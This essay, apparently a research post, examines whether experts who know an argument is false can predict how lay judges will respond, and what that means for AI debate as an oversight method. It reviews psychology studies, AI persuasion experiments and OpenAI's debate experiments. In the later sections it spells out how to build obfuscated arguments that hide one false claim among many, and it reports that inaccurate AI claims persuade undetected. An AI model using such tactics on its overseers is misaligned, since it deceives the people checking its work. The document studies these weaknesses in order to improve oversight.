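With an ω of 0.12, the expert underestimates the false argument's persuasiveness by 7 points, which is within the sampling error of a panel of a hundred laypeople. With an ω of 0.40, the error is 24 points, and even a panel of about twenty laypeople would usually be more accurate.

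### When the order changes

If ω is the same for every argument, the expert underestimates every risk but still ranks the risks correctly, because (1 − ω)p rises with p. Such an expert has poor calibration but perfect resolution. The ranking is lost only when ω is 1, because the expert then predicts that no false argument will fool anyone.

If ω varies between arguments, the expert can also rank them wrongly. Suppose three false arguments would fool 20%, 50% and 80% of laypeople, and the expert's ω for them is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. The expert predicts 18%, 25% and 8%, and so ranks the most deceptive argument as the least risky.

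Such a large reversal requires ω to vary a lot between arguments. The argument that fools 80% of people looks safer than the one that fools 20% only if its ω is above 0.775. When the rates are closer, a much smaller difference in ω can reverse the order. An argument that fools 50% of people, with an ω of 0.5, would be predicted to fool 25%. It would look less misleading than one that fools 40%, with an ω of 0.3, which would be predicted to fool 28%.

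The size of the bias probably varies. The Diamond Shamrock report contained a clue that looked obvious in hindsight, and not every report does. Birch and Bloom, in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, found that the size of the bias depended on how plausible an event seemed. With arguments, the worst case would be a flaw that most laypeople miss but that looks obvious once someone knows about it, like the missing shadow in the picture experiment, because both p and ω would be high. Other persuasive arguments have flaws that are hard to explain even to someone who knows where they are, and an expert would probably expect laypeople to miss those. Whether ω tends to rise or fall with persuasiveness is an open question.

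Algebra teachers are an example of experts who misjudged which problems students find harder. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers’ and Researchers’ Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, describe tests in which high-school students solved matched problems in different forms. In one problem, students had to find the hourly wage of a waiter who worked 6 hours, made $66 in tips and earned $81.90 in total. In another, they had to solve x × 6 + 66 = 81.90. In the larger of two samples, 171 students solved 60% of the algebra problems presented as stories and 29% of those presented as equations.

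High-school teachers overestimated the difficulty of algebra story problems. In *Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001), 39 of them ranked six types of problem by difficulty and generally rated algebra stories hardest, because they assumed a student would have to translate the story into an equation before solving it. That was the teachers' own method, but many students never wrote an equation. On more than half of the algebra stories in the smaller sample, students worked backwards, for example by subtracting the tips from the total and dividing by the hours.

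The high-school teachers' ranking had no correlation with the students' results. A group of 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, did much better, with a rank correlation of 0.73. The ranking covered only six types of problem, and the two groups of teachers also taught children of different ages, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. Difficulty in algebra is also different from persuasiveness. Still, a uniform ω could not produce a result like this, because it would not change the order of the problem types.

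The trivia experiments by Tullis and Feder point the other way, since students ranked questions better when they had seen the answers. Some evidence from a task much closer to oversight does too. For *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science fiction stories. People who had read the whole text answered each question and then named the best "distractor", the most tempting wrong option. Other people tried to answer after only 45 seconds with the text, and their mistakes showed which wrong options tempted people who did not know the story.

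In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) selected wrong answers for writers to defend. They accepted a wrong option if at least three of the five hurried readers had picked it, or if more than half of the informed readers had named it the best distractor. New judges then had 90 seconds to choose between the right answer and the wrong one, using the text, an argument for each answer and supporting quotations.

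Judges were right 67.7% of the time when only the informed readers had singled out the wrong option, and 71.2% of the time when only the hurried readers had. The informed readers' choices therefore fooled slightly more judges, whereas they should have fooled fewer if knowing the story had ruined those readers' sense of what was misleading. Without any arguments or quotations the difference was larger, 62.5% against 70.2%, so the informed readers' options were probably not just easier to argue for. Parrish and colleagues had expected the reverse when judges saw only the text, and had no compelling explanation. Part of the reason may be that three mistakes out of five are weak evidence that an option is tempting, though this would better explain finding no difference than finding that the informed readers' options fooled more judges.

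This is reassuring about experts who choose between a few wrong answers to one question. It is less informative about experts who rank finished arguments on different questions, where ω can vary more. The informed readers also disagreed a lot about which wrong answer was the best distractor. Their agreement on this was only 0.21, compared with 0.71 on which answer was right, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When Michael and colleagues took wrong answers from this collection for their debates, they used the option that informed readers had named most often, which is more reliable than a single expert's ranking because it averages out some of the noise.

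### Screening arguments for a test set

Ranking errors matter most when experts decide which arguments real non-experts will see. To save money, researchers with hundreds of false arguments might ask an expert to pick the few dozen most likely to mislead, then pay for human verdicts only on those.

The three arguments would fool 20%, 50% and 80% of laypeople, but the expert predicts 18%, 25% and 8%. If there is only enough money to test two, the expert keeps the first two and drops the third. Lay judges then read those two, and on average 35% accept the false conclusion. The average would have been 50% for all three arguments and 65% for the two most misleading. The error comes from the expert's selection, not the judges' verdicts, and hiring more judges would not fix it because they would still never see the argument that fools 80% of people.

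An expert with a constant ω would have picked the right two. But if the researchers use a fixed cut-off, they can discard deceptive arguments even when ω is constant. Suppose they drop every argument that the expert expects to fool fewer than 30% of laypeople. With an ω of 0.5, this removes every argument that would really fool fewer than 60%, including the one that fools half of its readers. Asking the expert for a ranking is therefore safer than asking which arguments are harmless.

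Screening also happens informally, when an experimenter drafting a question abandons a false answer because it seems too obviously wrong for anyone to believe. Experimenters usually keep no record of the discarded answer, so nobody can check later whether people would have believed it.

### Where the model may fail

The formula (1 − ω)p depends on the expert rejecting the false argument with complete confidence. But an expert can know that a conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. Barnes and colleagues ran into this problem with arguments so large that the honest debater knew there was a flaw somewhere but could not locate it. An expert in this position may find the argument fairly persuasive and expect laypeople to react in the same way. If e is the share of people the expert would expect to accept the argument if everyone read it as the expert does, the prediction becomes

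predicted p = ωe + (1 − ω)p

When e is 0, this is the original formula. When e and ω are both 0.5, the expert predicts that an argument that fools 60% of people will fool 55%, which is nearly right, and that one that fools 20% will fool 35%, which is too high. The expert underestimates the risk only when e is lower than p, meaning the argument looks weaker to the expert than to laypeople. This is probably usual for short arguments with one clear mistake, like the one about the bubble, and less common for long technical ones.

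The formula also assumes that the expert could predict p correctly without knowing the answer. Students without the answer could do this for earnings forecasts, but in the picture experiment even they overestimated their classmates. If an expert overestimates how gullible laypeople are, that error may cancel the effect of knowing the answer. For example, if an argument fools 40% of people and the expert would otherwise have guessed 80%, an ω of 0.5 lowers the prediction to the correct 40%.

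A third problem would remain even if experts had no bias. An expert predicts the effect of the arguments that exist, while a capable system might produce much better ones. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 deceived judges 13% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, while human consultants, many of them competitive debaters, deceived them 40% of the time. An expert who read GPT-4's arguments and predicted 13% would have been right about GPT-4 but 27 points too low for the human consultants. An expert with an ω of 0.5 would have predicted 6.5%. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a similar pattern in earlier experiments that used only language models as consultants, where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

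The same difficulty limits what a successful debate experiment can establish. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their judges may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed better strategies. Checking this from the transcripts would mean inventing those strategies and then, as they put it, "guessing whether the judge would fall for them". The person guessing would already know which answer is false, and couldn't check the guess against real verdicts because no judge has heard those arguments.

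## How well people predict what will persuade or mislead others

Psychologists and communication researchers have also studied predictions about messages, including whether other people will understand them and change their minds. These studies are closer to the case of an argument about melting ice than those on company earnings and hidden shadows.

### Messages that seem clearer than they are

Newton (1990), in *The rocky road from actions to intentions*, asked people to tap out the rhythm of a well-known song and estimate the chance that a listener would recognise it. Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) report in *Egocentrism over e-mail* that the tappers expected about 50% of listeners to succeed, and about 3% did. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, but listeners hear only knocks. The tappers overestimated by 47 of a possible 97 points, a bias index of about 0.48. The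 picture experiment gives the same index when measured from the true figure. Some of the overestimate may come from general optimism about listeners rather than from knowing the song.

Kruger and colleagues found a similar error in ordinary writing. In one experiment, students sent a partner a mixture of sarcastic and serious statements, either by e-mail or as voice recordings. Senders in both groups expected the partner to recognise the tone nearly 80% of the time. Partners did so about three-quarters of the time with voice recordings, but only 56% of the time with e-mail, when guessing would have given 50%. The e-mail senders had not allowed for the missing tone of voice. In a later experiment, senders were less overconfident if they first had to read their statements aloud in the wrong tone.

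Speakers also overestimate how often listeners understand them face to face. According to the University of Chicago Chronicle, the psychologist Boaz Keysar and a graduate student, Henly, had people read ambiguous sentences to listeners, such as "Angela shot the man with the gun". The speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%, according to the essay *Illusion of Transparency*. People who only overheard the speakers expected listeners to understand 56% of the time. An expert who writes the rebuttal to a false argument may likewise expect more judges to follow it than do.

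People can overestimate how clear something is to others even when their own understanding is wrong. *Language Users as Problem Solvers* (Keysar, 1998) describes an experiment with archaic idioms such as "the goose hangs high". Some people learned the idiom's original meaning, that the future looks promising, and others learned that it means the future looks gloomy. Each group thought the meaning it had learned made more sense, and expected someone who had never heard the idiom to prefer that meaning too. Fischhoff's students had behaved similarly when he gave them false outcomes. An expert who is confidently wrong about an argument would presumably misjudge how laypeople will see it in the same way as an expert who is right.

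Keysar's best-known experiments, first published in 1994, are about sarcasm. In one story, June recommends a restaurant to Mark, who takes his parents there and has a poor dinner. The next morning Mark tells her that it was "marvelous, just marvelous". June doesn't know how the dinner went, so its quality shouldn't affect whether she hears sarcasm. Other readers got a version in which the dinner was good. According to *Illusion of Transparency*, 59% of readers who knew the dinner was bad expected June to notice sarcasm, compared with 3% of those who read that it was good. The difference was just as large when Mark left a written note, so readers were not simply imagining a sarcastic voice. The difference grew when readers had to answer quickly, which is a reason to be wary of quick expert verdicts.

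But the effect disappeared in the version of the story that most resembles deception. Mark again disliked the restaurant, but he praised it to avoid making June feel bad, so his praise was a white lie. Readers rated how sarcastic the remark would seem to June. The average was 6.5 when Mark was being sarcastic, about 4.4 when he was lying to be kind, and 4.6 when he had enjoyed the meal. Readers of the white lie knew that Mark disliked the restaurant but did not assume that June would realize it. Keysar's explanation is that people project what a speaker is trying to communicate, not everything they know.

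If so, an expert who knows that someone is trying to mislead may find it fairly easy to imagine a misled listener. This is the best reason in these studies to expect the bias to be small for false arguments. However, June cannot discover from Mark's words alone that the food was bad, while a layperson could find the flaw in the bubble argument by reading it. The expert has to estimate how often people do find it, and the white-lie story requires no such estimate.

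The sarcasm result is also disputed. Gerrig, Ohaeri and Brennan (2000), in *Illusory transparency revisited*, reproduced it with Keysar's stories and then added a version that left out how the dinner went. Readers of that version were as likely to judge the remark sarcastic as readers who knew the dinner was bad. Gerrig and colleagues conclude that readers were assuming that characters in stories behave cooperatively and rationally, rather than being misled by what they knew. In *What can we conclude from speakers behaving badly?*, they also suggest that the experiments gave participants hints about the expected answer.

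Comparison with the control group doesn't quite eliminate the effect. If readers without the information answered like those who knew the dinner was bad, then only those who knew it was good answered differently, and their knowledge may have influenced them. But June is a fictional character, so nobody can check these predictions against what she understood. The tapping and e-mail studies are better evidence because they had real receivers.

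### Rating and forecasting persuasion

People can understand an argument and still reject it, so predicting whether it will persuade them takes more than predicting whether they will understand it. Campaign designers often ask people how persuasive they find a message, or expect it to be, because this is cheaper than measuring whether it changes anyone's mind. O'Keefe (2018), in *Message Pretesting Using Assessments of Expected or Perceived Persuasiveness*, compared such ratings with measured effects for 151 pairs of messages. The higher-rated message was more persuasive in about 58% of pairs, not much better than chance. The curse of knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason the ratings predicted so poorly, because raters in such tests usually have no special knowledge to set aside.

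Some evidence is more favourable to these ratings. *Does perceived message effectiveness cause persuasion or vice versa?* includes two data sets of about 200 people each on fear appeals, which try to frighten people into changing their behaviour. The results fitted the idea that people who judge a message effective are then persuaded by it. But a correlation between people's ratings and their own attitudes does not show which of two messages works better. If some people like most messages and are also persuaded by most of them, ratings and persuasion would be correlated among the readers of each message, even if the message with the lower average rating changed more minds. Someone who selects false arguments for a test set has to compare the arguments, so such a correlation is of little use to them.

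Raters may also be judging something other than persuasiveness. *The perceived effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a study of 155 students and 100 people from the wider community, found that ratings of a message's effectiveness combine an overall opinion of its impact with opinions about its particular qualities. An expert asked how convincing the bubble argument is could easily grade how well it is written instead.

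Political consultants are paid partly to predict which messages will persuade people. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) used experiments with about 67,000 people to measure how persuasive 172 campaign messages on 21 issues were. They also asked roughly 1,500 practitioners and 21,000 members of the public to predict the messages' effects. The practitioners worked for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy organisations, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

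Practitioners and members of the public both did barely better than chance. The public greatly overestimated the messages' effects, while practitioners were more realistic. Once Broockman and colleagues allowed for that difference, the practitioners' predictions were not meaningfully better. Experience seems to have improved their calibration but not their ability to tell which messages would persuade more. Practitioners who had many years in the job, or who considered themselves experts on the issue, did no better than the rest.

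Political messages may be unusually hard to rank because their effects are so similar. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters*, analysed 146 experiments that US campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements were more persuasive than others, but the differences were small, and common theories about what makes advertising work predicted them poorly. False arguments probably vary more in their effects. Tullis and Feder's trivia questions varied widely in difficulty, and students ranked them fairly well. An expert may therefore be better at finding the most misleading arguments than a political consultant is at finding the best advertisement.

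Academics and practitioners were both better than members of the public at predicting the results of a large experiment on ways to strengthen democratic attitudes in the United States. Practitioners were better than academics at identifying what would work, but worse at identifying what would not.

None of these forecasters knew a correct answer that the audience lacked, so their errors are not examples of the curse of knowledge. They do suggest how much error would remain without that bias. An expert who could forget which conclusion was false would still face the problem the practitioners faced, and might still rank the arguments badly.

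### The third-person effect

Experts could also make the opposite mistake and expect laypeople to believe almost anything. In 1983 the sociologist W. Phillips Davison described the third-person effect, the tendency to think that messages influence other people more than oneself. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the Third-Person Perception*, combined 372 estimates from 106 studies. On average, people rated the influence on others about 0.65 standard deviations higher than on themselves. The difference is usually larger for messages that people would not want to be influenced by, which would include false arguments.

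When people say that a message affects others more than themselves, they may be overrating the effect on others or underrating the effect on themselves. In *A Cognitive Toolbox for Persuasion*, Garcia-Marques and Loureiro asked people how much they and others are influenced by features such as argument quality and a speaker's expertise and attractiveness. They used the difference between the two answers to measure how biased people think others are. To find out whether people are right about others, researchers also have to measure how much those others change their minds.

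In *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories*, Douglas and Sutton (2008) tested how well people judge persuasion in themselves and in others. One group of students read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then rated how much they and their classmates agreed with claims about it. They also estimated how they and their classmates would have rated the claims before reading. As a baseline, a second group from the same population rated the claims without reading the theories. The readers accurately estimated how much their classmates' views had changed but underestimated the change in their own. So in this case the third-person effect, the tendency to think others are more easily influenced than oneself, came from misjudging oneself, and it would not have distorted an estimate of the risk that others would be deceived.

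There is other evidence that people overrate persuasion. The members of the public who forecast the results of Broockman and colleagues' experiments greatly overestimated how much the messages would persuade people. Stafford, in *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, argues that people too readily think of advertising as manipulation and believe that personalised messages have special power, when much persuasion comes from facts and evidence. An expert who shares these beliefs and has had little contact with laypeople may start with a low opinion of their judgment.

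The third-person effect and the curse of knowledge can both affect the same prediction. Suppose a physicist is certain that the bubble argument would never fool a physicist, but expects it to fool 15% of laypeople. The physicist thinks others are more easily persuaded, as the third-person effect implies. If the argument actually fools 40% of laypeople, the physicist has still underestimated the risk by 25 percentage points.

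An expert overestimates how many people an argument will fool only if their low opinion of laypeople outweighs the effect of knowing the answer. With a bias weight of 0.40, an expert would overestimate this for an argument that fools 20% of people if they would have guessed more than 33% without knowing the answer. For an argument that fools 50%, that guess would have to be more than 83%, and for one that fools over 60%, no guess would be high enough. If the two biases combine in this way, experts are most likely to exaggerate the danger of arguments that fool few people and to underestimate the danger of those that fool most.

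These studies do not establish which bias is stronger for an expert who knows that the argument they are reading is false. The students who read about Princess Diana were not told which claims were true, and the political messages had no correct answer. A direct test would repeat the picture experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues with false arguments instead of pictures, and compare predictions from people who know that an argument is false with predictions from people who don't.

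### When an AI system does the persuading

An expert's sense of what persuades people comes mostly from arguments by other people, and AI systems can now persuade better than the best human persuaders researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic instead.

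The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, among them four world champions. They chose by vote the proposals they expected to argue most persuasively, and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The most persuasive could win £1,000. Compared with the control group, laypeople moved opinion by 4.7 points and the debaters moved it by 8.3. The AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and were ahead on all ten proposals.

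Hackenburg and colleagues then coached 43 of the debaters to help them catch up. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters practised against the AI, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's opinion, and could look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could be chance, and they were still about 4 points behind the AI. Anyone who took these coached debaters as the limit of persuasion would have missed about 30% of the AI's effect.

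The AI's advantage over professional canvassers was larger in the fourth experiment, where each tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence. The AI was therefore more than three times as effective at raising donations, but it had been only roughly twice as effective as canvassers from the same firm at changing policy opinions. Because the ratio differed between tasks, an expert couldn't correct a forecast based on human persuaders by multiplying it by a fixed number.

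Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's advantage. It wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', it did no better than the coached debaters. Its factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is only a correlation between group averages, but it fits the experimental result. An expert who reads one short passage from an AI system may judge that passage fairly well and still underestimate the effect of a whole conversation.

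Claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the number of all claims did. People were also very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. An expert would see many of those errors and might wrongly expect each one to make the persuader less credible to this audience. An expert who found a third of the claims false could therefore predict failure for a conversation that worked about as well as an accurate one.

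The experiments measured persuasion, not forecasts of it, so the size of an expert's error has to be inferred. The policy questions also had no correct answer, and a shift on a 100-point scale is not the same as accepting a false conclusion. A closer equivalent is the share of people who went from opposing a proposal to supporting it, which was 48% after talking to the AI and between 24% and 34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. Nobody argued the other side in these conversations, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

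The effects faded over the following months. Among people who answered a follow-up survey in September 2026, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading is less reassuring for oversight than for elections, because an overseer who approves a system's work usually does so soon after reading the case for it. The AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points at the 25th percentile of prior knowledge and 5.4 at the 75th). A forecast based on human persuaders would therefore underestimate the AI's effect most for the judges who know least.

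## OpenAI's debate experiments of 2019 and 2020

In 2019 and 2020, a team at OpenAI looked for rules of debate that would let lay judges pick out the truth. Team members who knew that an argument was false informally predicted how laypeople would respond to it, which nobody had to do in the persuasion studies. The team also collected verdicts from real judges. Its two write-ups mix the predictions with the verdicts, so it takes some work to tell which conclusions depend on which.

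Barnes and colleagues followed the plan in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, which was to have people play the AI debaters and apply the lessons to machine learning later. Both debaters understood physics, but one stayed honest throughout while the other defended a clearly worse answer. The questions, including the one about the melting ice cube, came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that require careful conceptual understanding but little mathematics. Judges had at most ten minutes per debate, but the team still aimed for more than 90% of verdicts to be correct.

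The experimenters looked for questions that smart, attentive judges often got wrong and debaters reliably got right. They also had to understand each question well enough to tell which claims in a debate were true. These aims conflict somewhat, because a question that confuses smart judges may confuse experimenters too. But the experimenters could read the answer, discuss it and study the problem until they understood it better than the judges did. So the judge was, by design, the only participant who did not know the answer.

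The team knew the official answers, but with several questions they noticed only while preparing the dishonest arguments that the question was underspecified and that there was a reasonable case for a different answer. Having to argue for the "wrong" answer had apparently made them take it more seriously.

### From crowd workers to internal testing

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and to compare their accuracy with two baselines. The first was judges' accuracy before reading anything. The second, which was harder to beat, was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the correct answer or a wrong one, a setup close to consultancy.

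The workers judging the debates rushed, and the team thought that judges might also need more contact with the debaters. It switched to better judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still did not work reliably, even when very smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, and judges lost track of which objections had been answered. The honest debater can in theory keep the debate on the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater often managed to change the subject.

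This is the firmest result in the first write-up, because real judges were trying to find the answer and often failed. It is a good reason to think that the early rules were inadequate. Barnes and colleagues do not report how often the judges failed, so there is no deception rate to compare with anyone's forecast.

Barnes and colleagues then tested new rules mostly without outside judges or debaters, because the rules still had many failures that were easy to find. They also settled on their two criteria, the 90% threshold and the feeling that dishonest answers were at a disadvantage. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, and checking a high threshold was faster than running statistical comparisons with baselines.

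People who know which debater is lying would tend to feel that the liar is at a disadvantage, whether or not a layperson would agree. A mistaken feeling alone could not get bad rules accepted, because the rules also had to meet the accuracy threshold. It could do more harm during internal testing, when the team had to rely on its own impressions to decide which problems to fix and which lies to try. The team might never have shown lay judges a lie that it thought was hopeless.

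Barnes and colleagues do not record who judged the internal debates or whether the judges knew the answers. A colleague who was new to a question could have judged it without knowing the answer, but only once, and the team had only a few questions it was particularly happy with. Many of the internal verdicts, though not necessarily all, therefore probably came from people who already knew the answers.

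### Cross-examination

Under the new rules, debaters broke their arguments into short claims and debated one disputed claim in each round. The judge decided the whole debate by the last round. This made it harder to evade questions, but ambiguous words became a problem. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the water would not necessarily spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement does not change. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning protected the claim being debated.

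The honest debater could try to explain this trick to the judge in the few words available, but Barnes and colleagues found that this did not seem to work reliably. Their solution was cross-examination, in which the honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate and can quote the answer to the judge. The copy does not yet know which meaning will be convenient. Copying an AI model is easy, but for human debaters the team proposed substitutes, such as a teammate who has seen only the earlier part of the debate.

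Barnes and colleagues reported that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In a worked example, the dishonest debater has committed to the second meaning. Barnes and colleagues expected the honest debater to win almost every such debate by pointing out that the air leaves the iceberg and so cannot sink with it.

People who understood icebergs very well were predicting what a layperson would find decisive. To them, the remark about the air exposes the whole trick, but a judge who is still unsure what displacement means might take it as one more claim about ice. The team had already found that a fairly similar explanation often failed, and it published no comparison of judges' accuracy with and without cross-examination. Cross-examination may well have helped, since it stops the dishonest debater from changing the story, but the curse of knowledge would make the evidence for it look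 stronger than it is.

In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol*, Barnes made the broader prediction in August 2020 that an honest debater who understood the answer and had practised a bit should win. Barnes asked for volunteers to prove the team wrong, and wanted people who were good at physics and deception and who believed that some dishonest strategy should win. They would debate trained honest debaters, and judges selected through Mechanical Turk would have five minutes to judge the final round. This is a good test of a prediction that informed people may have made too confidently, because people who disagree with it look for a counterexample and people who don't know the answer decide whether they have found one.

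### Screening the judges

By the end of 2020 the team was selecting its judges more carefully. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that workers recruited through Positly, a service for online studies, had judged debates poorly, at least partly because they were inattentive or reasoned badly. The team therefore gave candidates five critical-reasoning questions and a quiz of physics problems much easier than those in the debates. It accepted people who got all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics problem wrong.

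The reasoning test screens out people who might believe a lie because they are careless. The physics quiz screens out people who know too much, a problem that later lost Bowman and colleagues two of their ten participants. One mistake on an easy quiz is weak evidence that someone knows little physics, but it is better than assuming so. Barnes told Daniel Filan in a 2021 podcast interview that the judges from Mechanical Turk did not know very much about physics.

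The team also kept the answer from the "question-definer," a helper debaters could ask to clarify the wording when they were unsure what a problem meant. This person had about as much physics knowledge as a judge and could read other problems from the same set, but could not see the debate either. Barnes and Christiano do not explain these restrictions. Presumably, someone who knew the answer might have interpreted the question in whatever way made that answer correct.

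The team had judges who had shown they were not experts. But Barnes and Christiano gave no accuracy figures for them, unlike later work such as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and did not base their main conclusion on these judges' verdicts.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The experiments' main conclusion was about false arguments that contain a fatal error neither debater can locate. An early example came in 2019, when Barnes played both debaters on a question about water squirting from two pipes. Barnes believed that without friction both jets had to travel equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow with lower pressure, to argue that the pressure was higher in one pipe, so its water would squirt further. The principle assumes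 that no energy is lost, so friction could not explain the difference. Barnes was therefore fairly sure that the argument contained a mistake, but could not find it.

Barnes and colleagues mention no judge's verdict on this debate, but the example is about what an expert can find, which doesn't depend on a verdict. The same person argued both sides. This is a realistic test because the plan for AI debate was also to use two copies of one model, so a liar would know exactly as much as the honest debater.

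A judge might still have preferred the perpetual-motion argument because it is simpler, but the team did not want to rely on that. It doubted that judges could weigh two large arguments in a field they did not understand, so it wanted them to settle a debate by checking one small claim.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had a general method for constructing what they called obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that would support the false answer and that has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both claims in the same way.

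A small example from logic shows how this hides the error. Let F be a false claim, and let A be a statement with even odds of being true, which neither debater can settle. The arrow in A ⇒ F means "if A, then F", which logicians count as false only when A is true and F is false. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Claims 1 and 2 together imply F, so at least one of them must be wrong. If A is true, the error is in claim 2, and if A is false, it is in claim 1. The honest debater knows this but doesn't know whether A is true, so they can't tell which claim to challenge.

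To defend these claims, the dishonest debater introduces two more statements with even odds, B and C:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Exactly one of these four claims is false. If A is true, then 1.1 and 1.2 are both true, and the false claim is 2.1 when C is true and 2.2 when C is false. If A is false, then 2.1 and 2.2 are both true, and the false claim is 1.1 when B is true and 1.2 when B is false. If the three statements are independent, each of the four claims has a one-in-four chance of being false.

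Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and an honest debater who has to guess at each step will find the false one less than once in a thousand debates. A judge who checks the final claim will almost always find it true.

The problem is hard because honest arguments can also be long. A dishonest critic can say of a sound argument what an honest critic would say of an obfuscated one, that it must contain a mistake but the mistake is too hard to find. Barnes and Christiano wrote out part of an honest argument for one of their physics questions. It had about 30 claims when it was less than half complete, and the two sides' probabilities for the final claims were never further apart than about 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, a judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which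 Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying.

Theorists have since dealt with the problem by rejecting fragile arguments. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed that one debater make the claims and the other only estimate how likely each is to be true. The first debater then has to show that one of these estimates is wrong. If neither debater can find a flaw, the second wins, so obfuscation no longer helps the first debater win.

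Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, let the second debater object that an argument is too sensitive to single errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If a debater says two-thirds of them do, when most do not, then at least about a quarter of the papers the debater counts as support do not support the claim. An opponent who checks a few of these at random will soon find one. If the debater says exactly 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn it, and the opponent would have to check all 50. Under the new rules, a debater who argues like this loses, even if the claim is true.

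Both groups of theorists model human judgment as an oracle that answers small questions, and their proofs assume its answers are correct. The protocols therefore help when an honest debater cannot find the flaw in an argument. They do not address whether a layperson would recognise a flaw once someone pointed it out, which is what an informed expert is most likely to predict wrongly.

### Which conclusions survive the bias

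The team's main conclusions came from people who knew different things.

| Conclusion | Who reached it | Did they know the answer? | Likely effect of the curse of knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges in early debates could not reliably find the truth | The judges, through their mistakes | No, since their task was to find it | None |
| An honest debater with practice should win | The researchers | Yes | Makes this conclusion too easy to reach |
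| Debaters cannot find the flaw in an obfuscated argument | The debaters and researchers | Yes, but not where the flaw was | Little or none |
| A judge could not tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one | The researchers | Yes | Makes this conclusion harder to reach |

The curse of knowledge makes informed people expect laypeople to see through lies, so it is a strong reason to doubt a prediction that judges will spot a particular lie, but a much weaker reason to doubt a prediction that the lie will fool them. The researchers who described obfuscated arguments reached their conclusion despite this bias and their own hopes. They had expected debate to work even for arguments far too long for anyone to check in full, a hope Barnes and Christiano called "overly optimistic".

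Lay judges might be more suspicious than the researchers thought and reject any long, complicated argument. Debate still wouldn't work, because long honest arguments would lose too. The method needs judges to accept true arguments more often than false ones, and people who already know which arguments are true tend to overestimate this difference. The researchers knew which arguments were false and still expected little or no difference, so their judgment again went against the bias.

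Their conclusion has another weakness. In a comment on *Debate update*, a reader asked whether other experts had seen the arguments and tried to find the flaws. The reply was "Not systematically", with a note that such experiments would be welcome. Perhaps a physicist who had spent a few weeks on problems of this kind would have found the errors quickly. If so, the researchers were wrong because they knew too little physics, not because of the curse of knowledge.

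The same reader took the finding to mean that an expert can usually build a false argument that an equally competent expert cannot fault and that does not immediately look suspicious. The reply was that this is right, except that the argument only has to look unsuspicious to the judge. An expert may find it suspicious but be unable to explain why, for example because the suspicion comes from having solved many similar problems.

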